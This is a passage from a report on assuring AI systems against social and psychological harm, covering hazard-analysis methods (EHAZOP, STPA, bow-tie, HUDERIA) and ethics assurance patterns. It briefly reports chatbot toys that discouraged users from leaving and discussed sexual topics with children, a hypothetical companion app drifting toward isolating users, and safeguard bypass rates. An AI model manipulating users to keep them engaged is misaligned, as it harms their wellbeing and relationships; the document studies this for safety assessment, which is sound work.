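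Parts of this meaning are open to dispute. Losing a job to a machine costs a person both wages and standing. The working meaning clearly covers only the loss of standing, although BS 8611 lists loss of employment without separating the two. People will disagree about whether the companion app's happy user has been harmed. An AI judge that harms nobody but has no legitimate authority falls outside social safety, which some will regard as a serious omission. Above all, the term "unacceptable" does not specify who decides. The user of the companion app may gladly accept the risk to her friendships, but her friends bear part of that risk and had no say.

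## Why are social harms harder to assure than physical ones?

To argue that the delivery robot is safe, its makers have to recognise a harm such as a broken ankle, trace it to the robot, compare the injury rate with a baseline, state where and how the robot will operate, and add up the risk. The makers of the companion app could try to take the same steps for loneliness and lost friendships, but each step would be harder.

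### Recognising the harm

Engineers can state many physical dangers so precisely that software can check for them. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of the American workshop, gives the examples of a drone that must not hit the ceiling and a car that must never exceed the speed limit. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a conversation that leaves someone less interested in her friends. The report also notes that software monitoring a system in use often lacks the "ground truth", a correct answer to check the output against. For example, a companion app doesn't detect when its user turns down a dinner invitation, whereas a robot's bumper sensor detects a collision immediately.

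People also disagree more about what counts as social harm. For example, someone could be relieved to spend fewer evenings with friends, while others would feel it as a loss. According to Fearnley and colleagues, safety engineers concentrated on physical harm partly because almost everyone considers it bad and partly because it is easier to observe and measure. Fearnley and Habli cite research finding that current laws and regulations don't define psychological harm, which makes it hard to say which risks cause it.

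Social harm can also occur when nothing has gone wrong technically. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how safety engineering developed around failures, such as a structure giving way or a chemical process overheating. Engineers generally assumed that a system working as intended was safe, and only recently began to question this openly, most of all for driverless cars. The assumption is even less reliable for social harm. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* (Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond), which reports on a 2023 workshop of AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers, concludes that harms to society come more often from systems that function correctly than from coding errors or biased data. An engineer looking for a fault in the companion app would find none, because the app is good company, as its designers intended.

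### Attributing the harm

When a robot hits a pedestrian, the fracture happens within a second of the collision, and investigators can read the robot's logs. If a user of a companion app becomes depressed after a year, the app is only one of many possible causes, and she may have started using it because she was already becoming depressed. Her chat logs would show every reply she received, but not how she would have felt without those replies.

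Even when a reply is plainly harmful, its cause may be unclear. Habli gives the example of a language model that recommends a medicine unsafely because its training data included promotional marketing. The recommendation is hard to trace to that material, which makes it hard to prevent similar recommendations or hold anyone accountable.

Slow harms are a particular problem for the safety cases that AI developers have begun to write. Feakins and colleagues criticise these cases for treating a model as safe to release because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. If an app takes a year to damage a friendship, a month of testing will not reveal the harm, so a clean result does not show that the app is safe.

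### Choosing a baseline

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because somebody would otherwise have driven most of the same trips. It is less clear what a companion app replaces. Without it, the user might have phoned a friend, watched television or joined a club, or she might have been lonely anyway.

Einarsson and colleagues list several things people could mean by calling an AI system safe. They could mean that it causes no harm, does more good than harm, causes less harm than whatever it replaces, or has the potential to cause less harm in future. A system can be safe in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose that 100 of an app's 1,000 users would have been severely lonely without it. The app helps 60 of them, but 30 other users become severely lonely because of it, which leaves 70 severely lonely people. The app has clearly caused harm, but it has helped twice as many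 people as it has hurt, and fewer people are severely lonely than if there were no app. If a volunteer visiting scheme would have left only 50 people severely lonely, the app is worse than that alternative.

Driverless cars raise a similar issue, since some of the people they injure would have been unhurt with a human driving. The companion app raises a further problem because its makers can choose the comparison that suits them, and nobody can easily show that it is the wrong one.

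A baseline also becomes harder to find as a technology spreads. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) imagined a country where everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer there would find no difference in smoking and conclude that the disease was genetic. Similarly, once nearly every teenager talks to chatbots, comparing those who became ill with those who did not would mainly show who was vulnerable to begin with, and could miss a harm that chatbots were doing to all of them.

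### Upstream and downstream safety

A safety case applies to a stated use in a stated setting, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use. McDermid, Jia and Habli distinguish "downstream" safety, the assessment of a system in its setting, from "upstream" safety, the assessment of a model's general capabilities largely apart from any particular use.

The precautions a humanoid robot needs depend on where it works. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Even simple hardware is hard to analyse for safety when the setting is left open. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that carmakers could fit in several arrangements,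 such as one at each wheel or one on the rear axle. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one specific design.

A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. "Trust your own judgement" is reasonable advice for a nervous student but dangerous for a man who believes strangers are sending him coded messages. Upstream testers can measure how persuasive a model is without knowing whether people will use it to give up smoking or to recruit for a cult. Not knowing the use also makes test results hard to interpret. In evaluations that McDermid and colleagues discuss, attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeeded in tens of per cent of cases, whereas safety engineers may aim for one failure in a million hours of operation. They point out that whether this success rate is acceptable, high as it looks, depends on the context of use, which the evaluations largely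 leave out.

McDermid and colleagues propose that upstream testers report the general ways a model goes wrong, so that engineers downstream can work out the consequences in their own setting. They describe this as a question for research. For example, if a developer reported that its model agrees too readily with users, the companion app's makers could ask what constant agreement would do to someone who is lonely or deluded.

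The remedy also requires cooperation that is often missing. Habli writes that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, and that the companies building on those models lack the access they need to estimate the likelihood of harm. Many people also use a general chatbot directly, perhaps for both homework and comfort, so no second company defines a narrower use and assesses it.

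### Small shifts across many people

Einarsson and colleagues describe some harms to society as a "death by a thousand cuts". One person who feels worse about her body after looking at social media may not seem badly harmed, but a system that does this to millions of people every day can do a great deal of damage.

Suppose that scores on a distress questionnaire follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that illness begins two standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) If Φ(*x*) is the share of people who score below *x* standard deviations above the mean, the share who are ill is

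1 − Φ(2) = 2.28%

Now suppose that a chatbot raises every user's score by 0.1 standard deviations. Anyone who was already more than 1.9 standard deviations above the old mean is now over the line:

1 − Φ(1.9) = 2.87%

The difference is about 0.6 percentage points, or 600,000 more people who are ill for every 100 million users.

Hardly anyone affected would notice a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in psychological distress. *Distribution of psychological distress is stable in recent decades* (Tomitaka, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2019) analysed American surveys that used the K6, a six-question scale scored from 0 to 24. The standard deviation was about 4 points, so a shift of that size would be about 0.4 points, but one person's score can only change by whole points.

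A randomised trial could still detect the shift. Researchers would give the chatbot to one group, or arm, and withhold it from another. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the number of people needed in each arm is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula squares the shift, detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people. A trial that counted cases of illness, rather than comparing average scores, would need about 11,000 people in each arm to distinguish an illness rate of 2.87% from one of 2.28%.

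A company with 100 million users could easily run trials this large, but many psychological trials are smaller. *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders* (Lo Moro, Soneson and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that offered Cambridge students a mindfulness course before their exams. It had just over 600 participants and found a moderate benefit. A trial with about 300 people in each arm has 80% power only for shifts of roughly 0.23 standard deviations or more, so it would probably miss the chatbot's effect.

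The figure of 600,000 depends on how distress scores are distributed. Tomitaka and colleagues found that K6 scores follow an exponential pattern over most of their range, with many people near zero and a long tail of higher scores. On average, 3.6% of people scored 13 or more, the usual cut-off for severe distress. If everyone's score rose by 0.4 points in a distribution like that, the share would grow to about 3.9%, an increase of roughly 330,000 people per 100 million. This is about half the first estimate but still a large number.

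Whether the shift is even across users matters more. On the same bell curve, if the chatbot has no effect on 95% of users but raises the scores of the other 5% by two standard deviations, the average shift is again 0.1. But half of the affected group are now over the line, and about 2.4 million more people are ill per 100 million users. Distress does sometimes change unevenly. *How is the distribution of psychological distress changing over time?* compares Britons born in 1958 with those born in 1970, and finds that in midlife the later group had larger shares of people with no symptoms and of people with many. A company that published only the average effect of its chatbot could therefore hide most of the harm.

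The line between well and ill is also less sharp than the calculation assumes. Tomitaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which the K6 cut-off identified only 34% of people with common mental illnesses. Lo Moro and colleagues discuss two British samples of people aged 14 to 24, in which around half of those who reported self-harm or suicidal thoughts had distress scores within one standard deviation of the mean. This fits Rose's more general argument that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. Lo Moro and colleagues acknowledge that his argument is controversial for mental illness. If it does apply, a chatbot company that looks only for users in crisis will miss much of the harm.

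### Stress at work

Several fields already manage harms that are mental, diffuse or slow to appear. Systemic harm may therefore not differ in kind from physical harm, although Fearnley and colleagues call the practical challenges of assessing systemic harm "intractable".

Workplace safety is the closest precedent for managing psychological harm. ISO 45003, an international standard published in 2021, gives employers guidance on psychosocial hazards, such as excessive workloads, bullying and having little control over one's job. Australia has gone further and made managing these hazards a legal duty. Its model safety regulations, amended in 2022, define a psychosocial hazard as one that may cause psychological harm and arises from the workplace, its equipment, people's behaviour, or how work is designed or managed. Employers must eliminate the risks or, failing that, minimise them as far as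 is reasonably practicable. They must also consider how hazards combine, because a bearable workload may become unbearable when a manager also bullies staff.

A court can find that an employer broke such duties without proof of what made a particular worker ill. In 2023, a court in the state of Victoria fined Court Services Victoria almost 380,000 Australian dollars under an older, more general safety law. Staff at the state's Coroners Court had faced traumatic material, heavy workloads and bullying, and one had taken her own life. The offence was failing to identify and assess the risks to staff's mental health, so prosecutors did not have to prove that work had caused her death.

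The same approach would let a regulator punish a companion app's makers for failing to look for harm, even if nobody could trace one user's depression to the app. However, workplace law relies on an employer who knows the staff, controls their conditions and must consult them. The app's makers control its design but know little about the rest of a user's life, and they have no contact with friends the user stops seeing.

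### Limits on air pollution

Governments limit air pollution without knowing whom it has killed. A 1993 study by Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Comparing cities avoided the problem in Rose's example, because the air people breathe differs more between cities than within one.

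Evidence of this kind supports limits that apply to everyone. In 2024, the European Union tightened its annual limit for fine particles from 25 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre, effective from 2030. Attributing a particular person's illness or death to pollution is much rarer. Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old Londoner with severe asthma, died in 2013. A coroner did not record air pollution as a cause of her death until 2020, and was the first in Britain to do so.

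Regulators can act on many small physical risks, such as air pollution, even when causes are mixed and delays are long. They measure exposure in the same units everywhere, compare places with different exposures, and count deaths, an outcome nobody disputes. Exposure to AI has no standard unit like micrograms per cubic metre. Hours of use are a poor substitute, because one user may spend an hour on algebra and another may spend it discussing the coded messages he thinks strangers are sending him. A popular model may also reach most countries within days, which leaves few places to compare.

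### Medicines after approval

Drug regulators expect to miss some harms before approval because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, so they collect reports from doctors and patients afterwards. Britain has done this through its Yellow Card scheme since 1964. The scheme was set up after thalidomide, a drug taken for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects.

Psychological harm can be hard to attribute to a product, as the history of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, shows. It went on sale in the United States in 2006, and reports of depression and suicidal behaviour followed. In 2009, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the drug its most prominent type of warning. But giving up smoking can itself cause low mood, so no one could tell from the reports whether the drug was responsible. The same baseline problem arises with the companion app's user,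 who might have been lonely anyway.

The FDA required the manufacturer to investigate. The resulting trial randomly assigned 8,144 smokers, about half of them with a history of psychiatric illness, to varenicline, another drug, nicotine patches or a placebo. The results, published in 2016, showed no significant increase in serious psychiatric effects from varenicline, and the FDA removed the warning. A regulator can approve a product, act on early suspicions of psychological harm, and later find out whether they were justified.

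That depended on the drug staying the same for the seven years between the warning and its removal. An AI developer may replace a model several times a year, so a trial that slow would end after people had stopped using the model it tested. The FDA could also order the study, and participants could take a placebo that looked like the drug, whereas a convincing placebo for a conversation is hard to imagine.

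The precedents make it hard to argue that psychological harm differs in kind from physical harm, because other fields have partly solved each of the difficulties it raises. They help less with harm to institutions. Employers, pollution researchers and drug regulators all ultimately count people who became ill or died, but there is no comparable count when voters stop trusting an election.

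## Can hazard analysis find social harms before release?

Trials and incident reports reveal a harm only after somebody has suffered it. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for harms while they can still change the design. Over the past decade, researchers and standards bodies have adapted several of its techniques to social harms. Most tests of these adapted techniques have been small so far. They show that people can use a technique to produce a plausible list of hazards, which is much easier than showing that the list is complete or correct.

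### A teddy bear on paper

Ethical risk assessment is the most direct adaptation of hazard analysis. It is an ordinary risk assessment that includes ethical hazards, such as deception. BS 8611 provides a starting list of these hazards, with advice on reducing each risk and checking that the remedy works.

In *RoboTed*, the roboticists Alan Winfield and Katie Winkle try this on an imaginary teddy bear with a Wi-Fi connection, cameras for eyes and a chatbot. It would recognise its owner's face, tell stories and sing. It would also act as a child minder, letting parents watch, listen and speak through it from elsewhere. Winfield and Winkle list 13 hazards, including tripping over the bear and the difficulty of recycling it. These five are the most relevant to social safety:

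| Hazard | What could happen | Level | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | The bear "needs to sleep" |
| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | The chatbot avoids language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | The bear announces child-minder mode and uses the parents' own voices |
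| Over-trust by the parents | They come to rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minder function |
| Lack of transparency | Without data logs, nobody can investigate an accident | High | Build in a secure data logger |

The exercise changed the design before anyone had built the bear. It added a sleep function and a data logger and removed one of the bear's main selling points.

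The ratings are less convincing. Winfield and Winkle don't explain why addiction is a medium risk and not a high one. They describe the levels as likelihoods, so the tables have no separate rating for severity. They acknowledge that hazards such as over-trust have no agreed measures and that the risk of psychological harm may vary between cultures, so they want designers to consult psychologists and a wide range of users. The tables also rarely include a way to check whether a remedy works. Only a trial with children could show whether a bear that falls asleep would curb obsessive play or upset a child who is already attached to it.

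### Guide words for a home robot

A ready-made list does little to help a team think of hazards that are not on it. To find those, engineers often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a group applies guide words such as "more" or "late" to each function of a system to imagine how it might go wrong. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the technique to ethical hazards. Participants ask what would happen if a robot did something more, less, earlier or later than its user expects, did the opposite, did something else as well, or never did it.

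They tried this on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, at the University of Hertfordshire. One of the functions they gave Ari was to watch a user's activity and facial expressions for signs of loneliness and offer to set up a video call with a relative. Three of the resulting entries were:

| Guide word | Scenario | Ethical hazard |
|---|---|---|
| More | Ari wrongly suggests that the user is lonely, and she begins to doubt her own feelings | Erosion of confidence |
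| More, applied to autonomy | Ari has learned when to stop monitoring, but the user thinks it is still watching | Deception |
| Opposite | Ari offers company only as a cure for feeling bad, which changes what socialising means to the user | Lack of associative control |

The group recorded 21 entries, covering two functions and Ari's physical design. It did not have time to cover some guide words or a third function, reminding the user to take medicine. Erosion of confidence and lack of associative control do not appear in BS 8611. Both are subtle, and a designer working only from the standard could easily have missed them.

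However, the only participants were the paper's five authors. They thought they would probably have missed three of the hazards without the guide words, but two of these, robot addiction and dehumanisation, are already in BS 8611. Winfield and Winkle had also identified addiction as a hazard for their bear without guide words. Menon and colleagues accept that taking part in their own study may have biased it, and they propose a larger one with a more diverse group. They also did not rate the hazards, so a designer given all 21 entries would not know which to deal with first.

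### A bow-tie for toxic messages

In a bow-tie diagram, an unwanted event sits at the centre, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Between them stand the controls: preventive ones before the event, and reactive ones after it. Fearnley and colleagues draw one for a chatbot that produces toxic content. Read from left to right, one path through it is:

weak monitoring by developers → **adversarial testing** → toxic output → **limits on use** → psychological harm

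The controls are in bold. Adversarial testing means trying to provoke bad output, and the limits cap how much a person can interact with the chatbot. More detailed versions also include conditions that would make a control fail, and controls against those conditions.

The main benefit is that gaps become easy to see. For example, limits on use might spare someone further cruel messages, but they don't help a person who has just read one. A reviewer looking at the right-hand side of the diagram would soon ask what the company does for that person.

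Toxic output suits a bow-tie diagram because it is a distinct event that testers can count. Fearnley and colleagues cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts. But a team has to choose the event before drawing the diagram, so a bow-tie is much better for organising what the team already knows about a hazard than for discovering one. It is also hard to choose a central event for a gradual harm, such as a friendship that fades over a year. Fearnley and colleagues offer their diagram only as an illustration and have not tested whether it improves a risk assessment.

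### Control and feedback

Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the observation that a system can cause harm even when none of its parts is broken. For example, if a thermostat is mounted just above a radiator, the room stays cold because the thermostat measures the air warmed by the radiator instead of the air in the rest of the room. An engineer who looked only for faulty parts would miss the problem, because the thermostat, boiler and radiator all work.

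In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe lists the four things Leveson says a controller needs, whether it is a machine, a person or an organisation. It needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process it controls, feedback about the state of that process, and a sound model of how the process behaves. Of these, the thermostat lacks proper feedback.

Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and lost their homes, and some of those affected died by suicide. A risk-classification system had helped select whom to investigate. In Dobbe's account, the system drew on illegitimate inputs, nobody had modelled what a false accusation would do to a family, and there were no safeguards against one. Dobbe concludes that analysts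 would "naturally" have identified such hazards had they included the human side of the process, but this judgement benefits from hindsight.

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, carried out a full STPA of a social harm. Dobbe is one of the authors. They studied Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who is eligible. The analysis had four steps:

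1. **Name the losses.** The main one was that an eligible person is refused benefits. Another was that people cannot contest a wrong decision.
2. **Map the controls and the feedback.** The map ran from national politicians down through the city council to the caseworker and the citizen.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** A necessary action might be missing, for instance, or someone might take an action at the wrong time or in the wrong circumstances.
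4. **Write loss scenarios.** These explain how an unsafe action could come about and lead to a loss.

In one scenario, Avola receives out-of-date information and wrongly advises against a claim. The caseworker trusts the software because it "implements the law", and may also be short of time and reluctant to write the justification required to disagree with it. The claimant's complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If staff handle each complaint separately, nobody notices a pattern, and the developers never hear that anything needs correcting.

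The scenarios are hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. Their most solid finding came from the city's own assessment of how the software affected fundamental rights. When the assessment asked how the city measured errors, the city answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city was therefore relying on caseworkers to catch errors without knowing how many there were. But Avola was already in use, so the study does not show what the same analysis would have revealed before release.

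Researchers have also compared STPA with an older technique, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team asks how each step of a process could fail. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both to the development of software that makes images from text. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) draws on a comparison of this kind and concludes that STPA is a more structured way to find possible sources of harm and identifies hazards in how a company organises its work. The evidence is limited because *Beyond the ML Model* covers a single case and none of its analysts had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

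An STPA covers only the losses that its analysts name in the first step. *E-LENS* (2025), which builds STPA into a method for assuring the ethics of AI, gives loss of fairness and loss of reputation as examples. If a company lists its own reputation but not its users' friendships, it could carry out the remaining steps perfectly and still leave those friendships unprotected.

### Rights, democracy and the rule of law

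The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states best known for its human rights court, has produced a broader method called HUDERIA. The Alan Turing Institute in London drafted the original proposal, which also included an assurance case called HUDERAC. Companies and public bodies can use all or part of HUDERIA, according to the Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026).

A team begins with a context-based risk analysis, in which it describes the system and the people it might affect, then works through risk factors in the system's setting, design and use. It maps the system's possible effects on 17 areas of concern, including mental integrity, privacy, children, democracy and the rule of law. The team also answers "zero questions", such as whether an existing process could solve the problem better than AI. If the system poses little risk, the team can stop here.

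For the others, the team reflects on how its members' backgrounds limit what they notice, and may then consult the people affected. It then assesses each possible harm in more detail and plans how to avoid it or, failing that, to reduce it, to restore people to their earlier situation or, as a last resort, to compensate them. The team repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

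HUDERIA divides severity into scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how far they can return to their earlier situation). Assessors weigh all three together with probability. The breakdown is more informative than a single rating of high, medium or low. For example, a chatbot that slightly raises the distress of 100 million users would score low on scale and very high on scope. HUDERIA allows assessors to consider such harms as well as grave harms to a few people. For democracy and the rule of law, it points them towards widespread and long-lasting effects.

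The Council of Europe does not prescribe a way to combine these judgements. Teams may use numbers, a risk matrix or words. The obvious approach is to score each part and multiply, as hospitals and factories do in FMEA, where severity, probability and difficulty of detection each get a score of up to 10. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why the result is unsound. The scores only put things in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nothing makes it twice as bad. Two very different failures can also end up with the same total:

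3 × 8 × 8 = 192 and 8 × 3 × 8 = 192

The first failure is mild and frequent, and the second is severe and much rarer. Raising each severity score by one point makes the totals 256 and 216, so the mild failure now looks more urgent. A HUDERIA team that multiplied scale, scope, reversibility and probability would have the same problem.

HUDERIA is not legally binding, and when the Council published the guidance in April 2026, it had not yet developed the detailed materials on consulting affected people. Because HUDERIA is guidance and not a trial, it provides no evidence of how many harms a team using it would find or miss.

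### One hazard, two analyses

To test hazard analysis, suppose that the companion app from the earlier sections sometimes discourages its user from seeing her friends. Products already do something similar. In 2025 the American consumer group PIRG tested toys containing AI chatbots for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The testers reported that two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving when they said they had to go (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

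EHAZOP's guide words work for software as well as robots, according to the project's website, Stories and Computing. The website also adds some guide words, including "as well as", for a side effect that the user doesn't notice. Applied to the app's replies when the user talks about her friends, they might produce these entries:

| Guide word | What if...? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| More | The app is unusually affectionate just as she is about to go out | She feels guilty and stays at home |
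| Never | She expects the encouragement a friend would give, and the app never offers any | Going out begins to seem less worthwhile |
| As well as | While comforting her after a quarrel, the app also confirms that her friend was to blame | She doesn't try to make up with her friend |

An STPA would start from the loss, which here is the end of friendships the user values. The hazard is a state of the whole system in which she is seeing less of her friends, the app is contributing to this, and nobody who could change the app knows. In the map of the system, managers set targets for developers, developers release versions of the app, and the app replies to the user. The feedback to developers and managers consists of hours of use, ratings and cancelled subscriptions.

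This arrangement fails three of Leveson's four conditions. The managers have a goal for how much people use the app but none for users' friendships. The developers can see how long a conversation lasted but not that the user cancelled dinner to continue it. Their model of the user is also wrong, because they take a long conversation as a sign of satisfaction. They meet the fourth condition, the ability to act, because they can change the app whenever they like.

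In the resulting loss scenario, the developers test two versions of the app, one of which makes it slightly harder to say goodbye. People using that version skip a few more evenings out and chat for longer, so it scores better in the test and the company releases it. If the same thing happens at every update, the app gets steadily better at keeping people at home, although nobody decided that it should. This is an example of Dobbe's more general point, taken from Leveson, that systems tend to drift towards higher risk in predictable ways.

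The two analyses lead to different remedies. The guide words identify particular moments in a conversation, which testers could script and developers could fix within weeks. They would probably not identify the company's method of choosing between versions as a problem, because participants consider hazards from the user's point of view and users never see that process. The STPA does identify it, and suggests that the company should stop choosing versions by hours of use alone and start regularly asking a sample of users how often they see their friends. But the STPA does not identify the quarrel, so a company would need both techniques to find both problems.

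Both analyses could miss the friends. The guide words don't cover them because they are not users, and the STPA includes them only if somebody lists their loss at the start. Neither technique estimates how often the app keeps anyone at home, and neither can determine whether a contented user has been harmed.

### Two teams, two lists

A team's findings depend on who is on it. When de Troya and colleagues asked six people to add to the map of Avola, staff from civil society organisations added ways to complain outside the city's own procedure. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve such software. Staff from the ombudsman's office, who mediate between citizens and the city, added the least and doubted that a map of the system suited their work. One of them remarked that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. But the ombudsman's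 staff also raised the possibility of out-of-date information, on which the first loss scenario depends. No welfare claimants or caseworkers took part, so nobody in the study could describe from experience receiving Avola's advice or overruling it.

A stronger test would be to have independent teams analyse the same system and compare their lists. Nobody appears to have done this for social harms, but health researchers have done it for medical ones. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two teams of five, matched by profession, examined the same process on the same day. One used a version of FMEA and found 72 risks, while the other used a quicker "what if" technique and found 61. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on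 the other.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean for completeness. Suppose that the lists had 30 risks in common, which is about the most that the result allows. The first team then found 30 of the second team's 61 risks, or 49%. If it also found 49% of all the risks there were, the total would be

72 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 147

Together the two lists would contain 103 different risks, so the teams would have missed more than 40. The true number could well be higher, because some risks are obvious to everybody, which makes two lists overlap more than they would by chance, and because the same people led both sessions. But the teams sometimes divided up the same risk differently, so the count is not exact.

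Some of the disagreement could be due to the teams using different techniques. But Potts and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Shebl and others in which two hospital teams both used FMEA. The teams mapped the process in similar ways but found few of the same risks, and they disagreed about how severe those were. Teams looking for social harms might agree even less, since hospital staff at least share an idea of what a bad outcome for a patient is.

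### Predictions and incidents

Shebl and her colleagues also compared their two teams' predictions with three years of the hospitals' incident reports. The teams had analysed how the hospitals used two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The reports contained 22 relevant incidents, and 13 of them (59%) were of a kind the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common type of incident, which neither team had thought of. The teams' estimates of how often each failure would happen had little relation to the number of reports, although staff don't report every incident.

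There seems to be no comparable study of social hazards. AI toys offer an informal check, because Winfield and Winkle published their assessment of a talking bear several years before such toys became common. Their list of hazards includes breaches of privacy and obsessive play, and PIRG has since raised privacy concerns and found toys that discourage children from leaving. But the list omits the bear saying something unsuitable for a child, which became the most prominent problem. One toy that PIRG tested in 2025 would discuss sexual topics at length and introduced new ones itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the assessment was a short demonstration and predates chatbots that can talk fluently about almost anything, but it does show how quickly a list can go out of date.

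A proper test of whether hazard analysis can find social harms before release would need a good record of incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) has begun to organise real cases by who was harmed and how, borrowing from the first steps of STPA. Researchers could compare such a collection with hazard analyses written before the incidents. The comparison would still favour sudden, visible harms, because an incident record contains only what somebody noticed and reported. For example, news outlets will report on a toy that talks about sex, but a user who gradually loses touch with her friends is unlikely to appear in any database.

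A correct prediction helps only if somebody acts on it. By late 2025, toymakers did not need a hazard analysis to know that their AI toys might say unsuitable things to children. A year later, NBC News found a plush cat, sold for children as young as three, that described massacres and gang rape, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw it after the journalists contacted them. By early December, Amazon had removed AI toys made by at least eight brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Amazon requires makers to get its approval before selling such toys, but Fairplay says it is unclear how Amazon will decide.

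## What assurance-case structures exist for ethical and social claims?

After a hazard analysis, a company still has to persuade others that it has dealt with the hazards it found. For physical hazards, it does this with an argument called a safety case. Researchers at the University of York and the Alan Turing Institute have produced some of the most developed proposals for arguing ethical and social claims in the same way. Most of these proposals are argument patterns, which are templates that a team fills in with details of its own system.

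### PRAISE

York researchers Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and Marten Kaas developed a pattern called PRAISE ("principles-based ethics assurance"), described in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. Its top claim is that using a given system for its intended purpose, in its intended setting, will be ethically acceptable. They define a use as acceptable if nobody affected by it could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

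This test comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Because anyone can object to anything, an objection counts as reasonable only if the person making it wants a decision that others could also accept. A resident who had to live with extra danger and got nothing in return would probably meet that condition, but an operator who rejected every limit on its profits would not.

Porter and her co-authors support the top claim with four principles from medical ethics. Beneficence becomes a claim that the system benefits particular groups of people. For each benefit, the team has to show what kind it is, how likely it is, how much it matters to that group, and that somebody will keep checking that the group receives it. Non-maleficence, or not doing harm, becomes a claim that the system causes no unjustified harm. The team argues this hazard by hazard, describing the kind, likelihood and severity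 of each and how it will be monitored.

Respect for autonomy becomes a claim that the system does not unduly limit people's control over their own lives. The system must not manipulate or deceive them, and they need a chance to consent or opt out and a way to stop it if it malfunctions. It should also respond to what matters to them. For example, a woman travelling alone at night may not want her driverless taxi to pick up a drunken stag party.

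The fourth principle, justice, comes directly below the top claim, and the other three feed into it. It requires an equitable distribution of the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy. A large total benefit is therefore not enough if the risks and limits fall unfairly on some people. Transparency supports all four principles. It requires the team to give reviewers the right amount of true, relevant and clear information.

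Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The team records benefits, risks and limits on autonomy in three separate tables. This is a shortened version of all three:

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Convenience, cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | The taxi may ignore their preferences |
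| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, filming by the taxi's cameras, poorer detection of some groups | The service may push them to change their daily habits |
| Human taxi drivers | None obvious | Loss of work | They share the road with a vehicle they may be unable to stop |
| Operator | Income | Legal and financial losses, damage to reputation | Not assessed |

The argument for justice then has three stages. The team first looks for unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risks and receives no benefit, as the taxi drivers do. Porter and colleagues assume that running the service would be unacceptable unless the operator can compensate the drivers, for instance by retraining them.

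Next, the team checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. People with disabilities might be unable to use it, or residents on low incomes might have to go further to find affordable transport. Finally, the people affected, or representatives they trust, discuss any remaining concerns with a team from several disciplines. They compare their intuitions with ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. The philosopher John Rawls called this back-and-forth reasoning "reflective equilibrium". In the example, the council might agree to publish air-quality data and to reconsider the service if pollution exceeds an agreed level.

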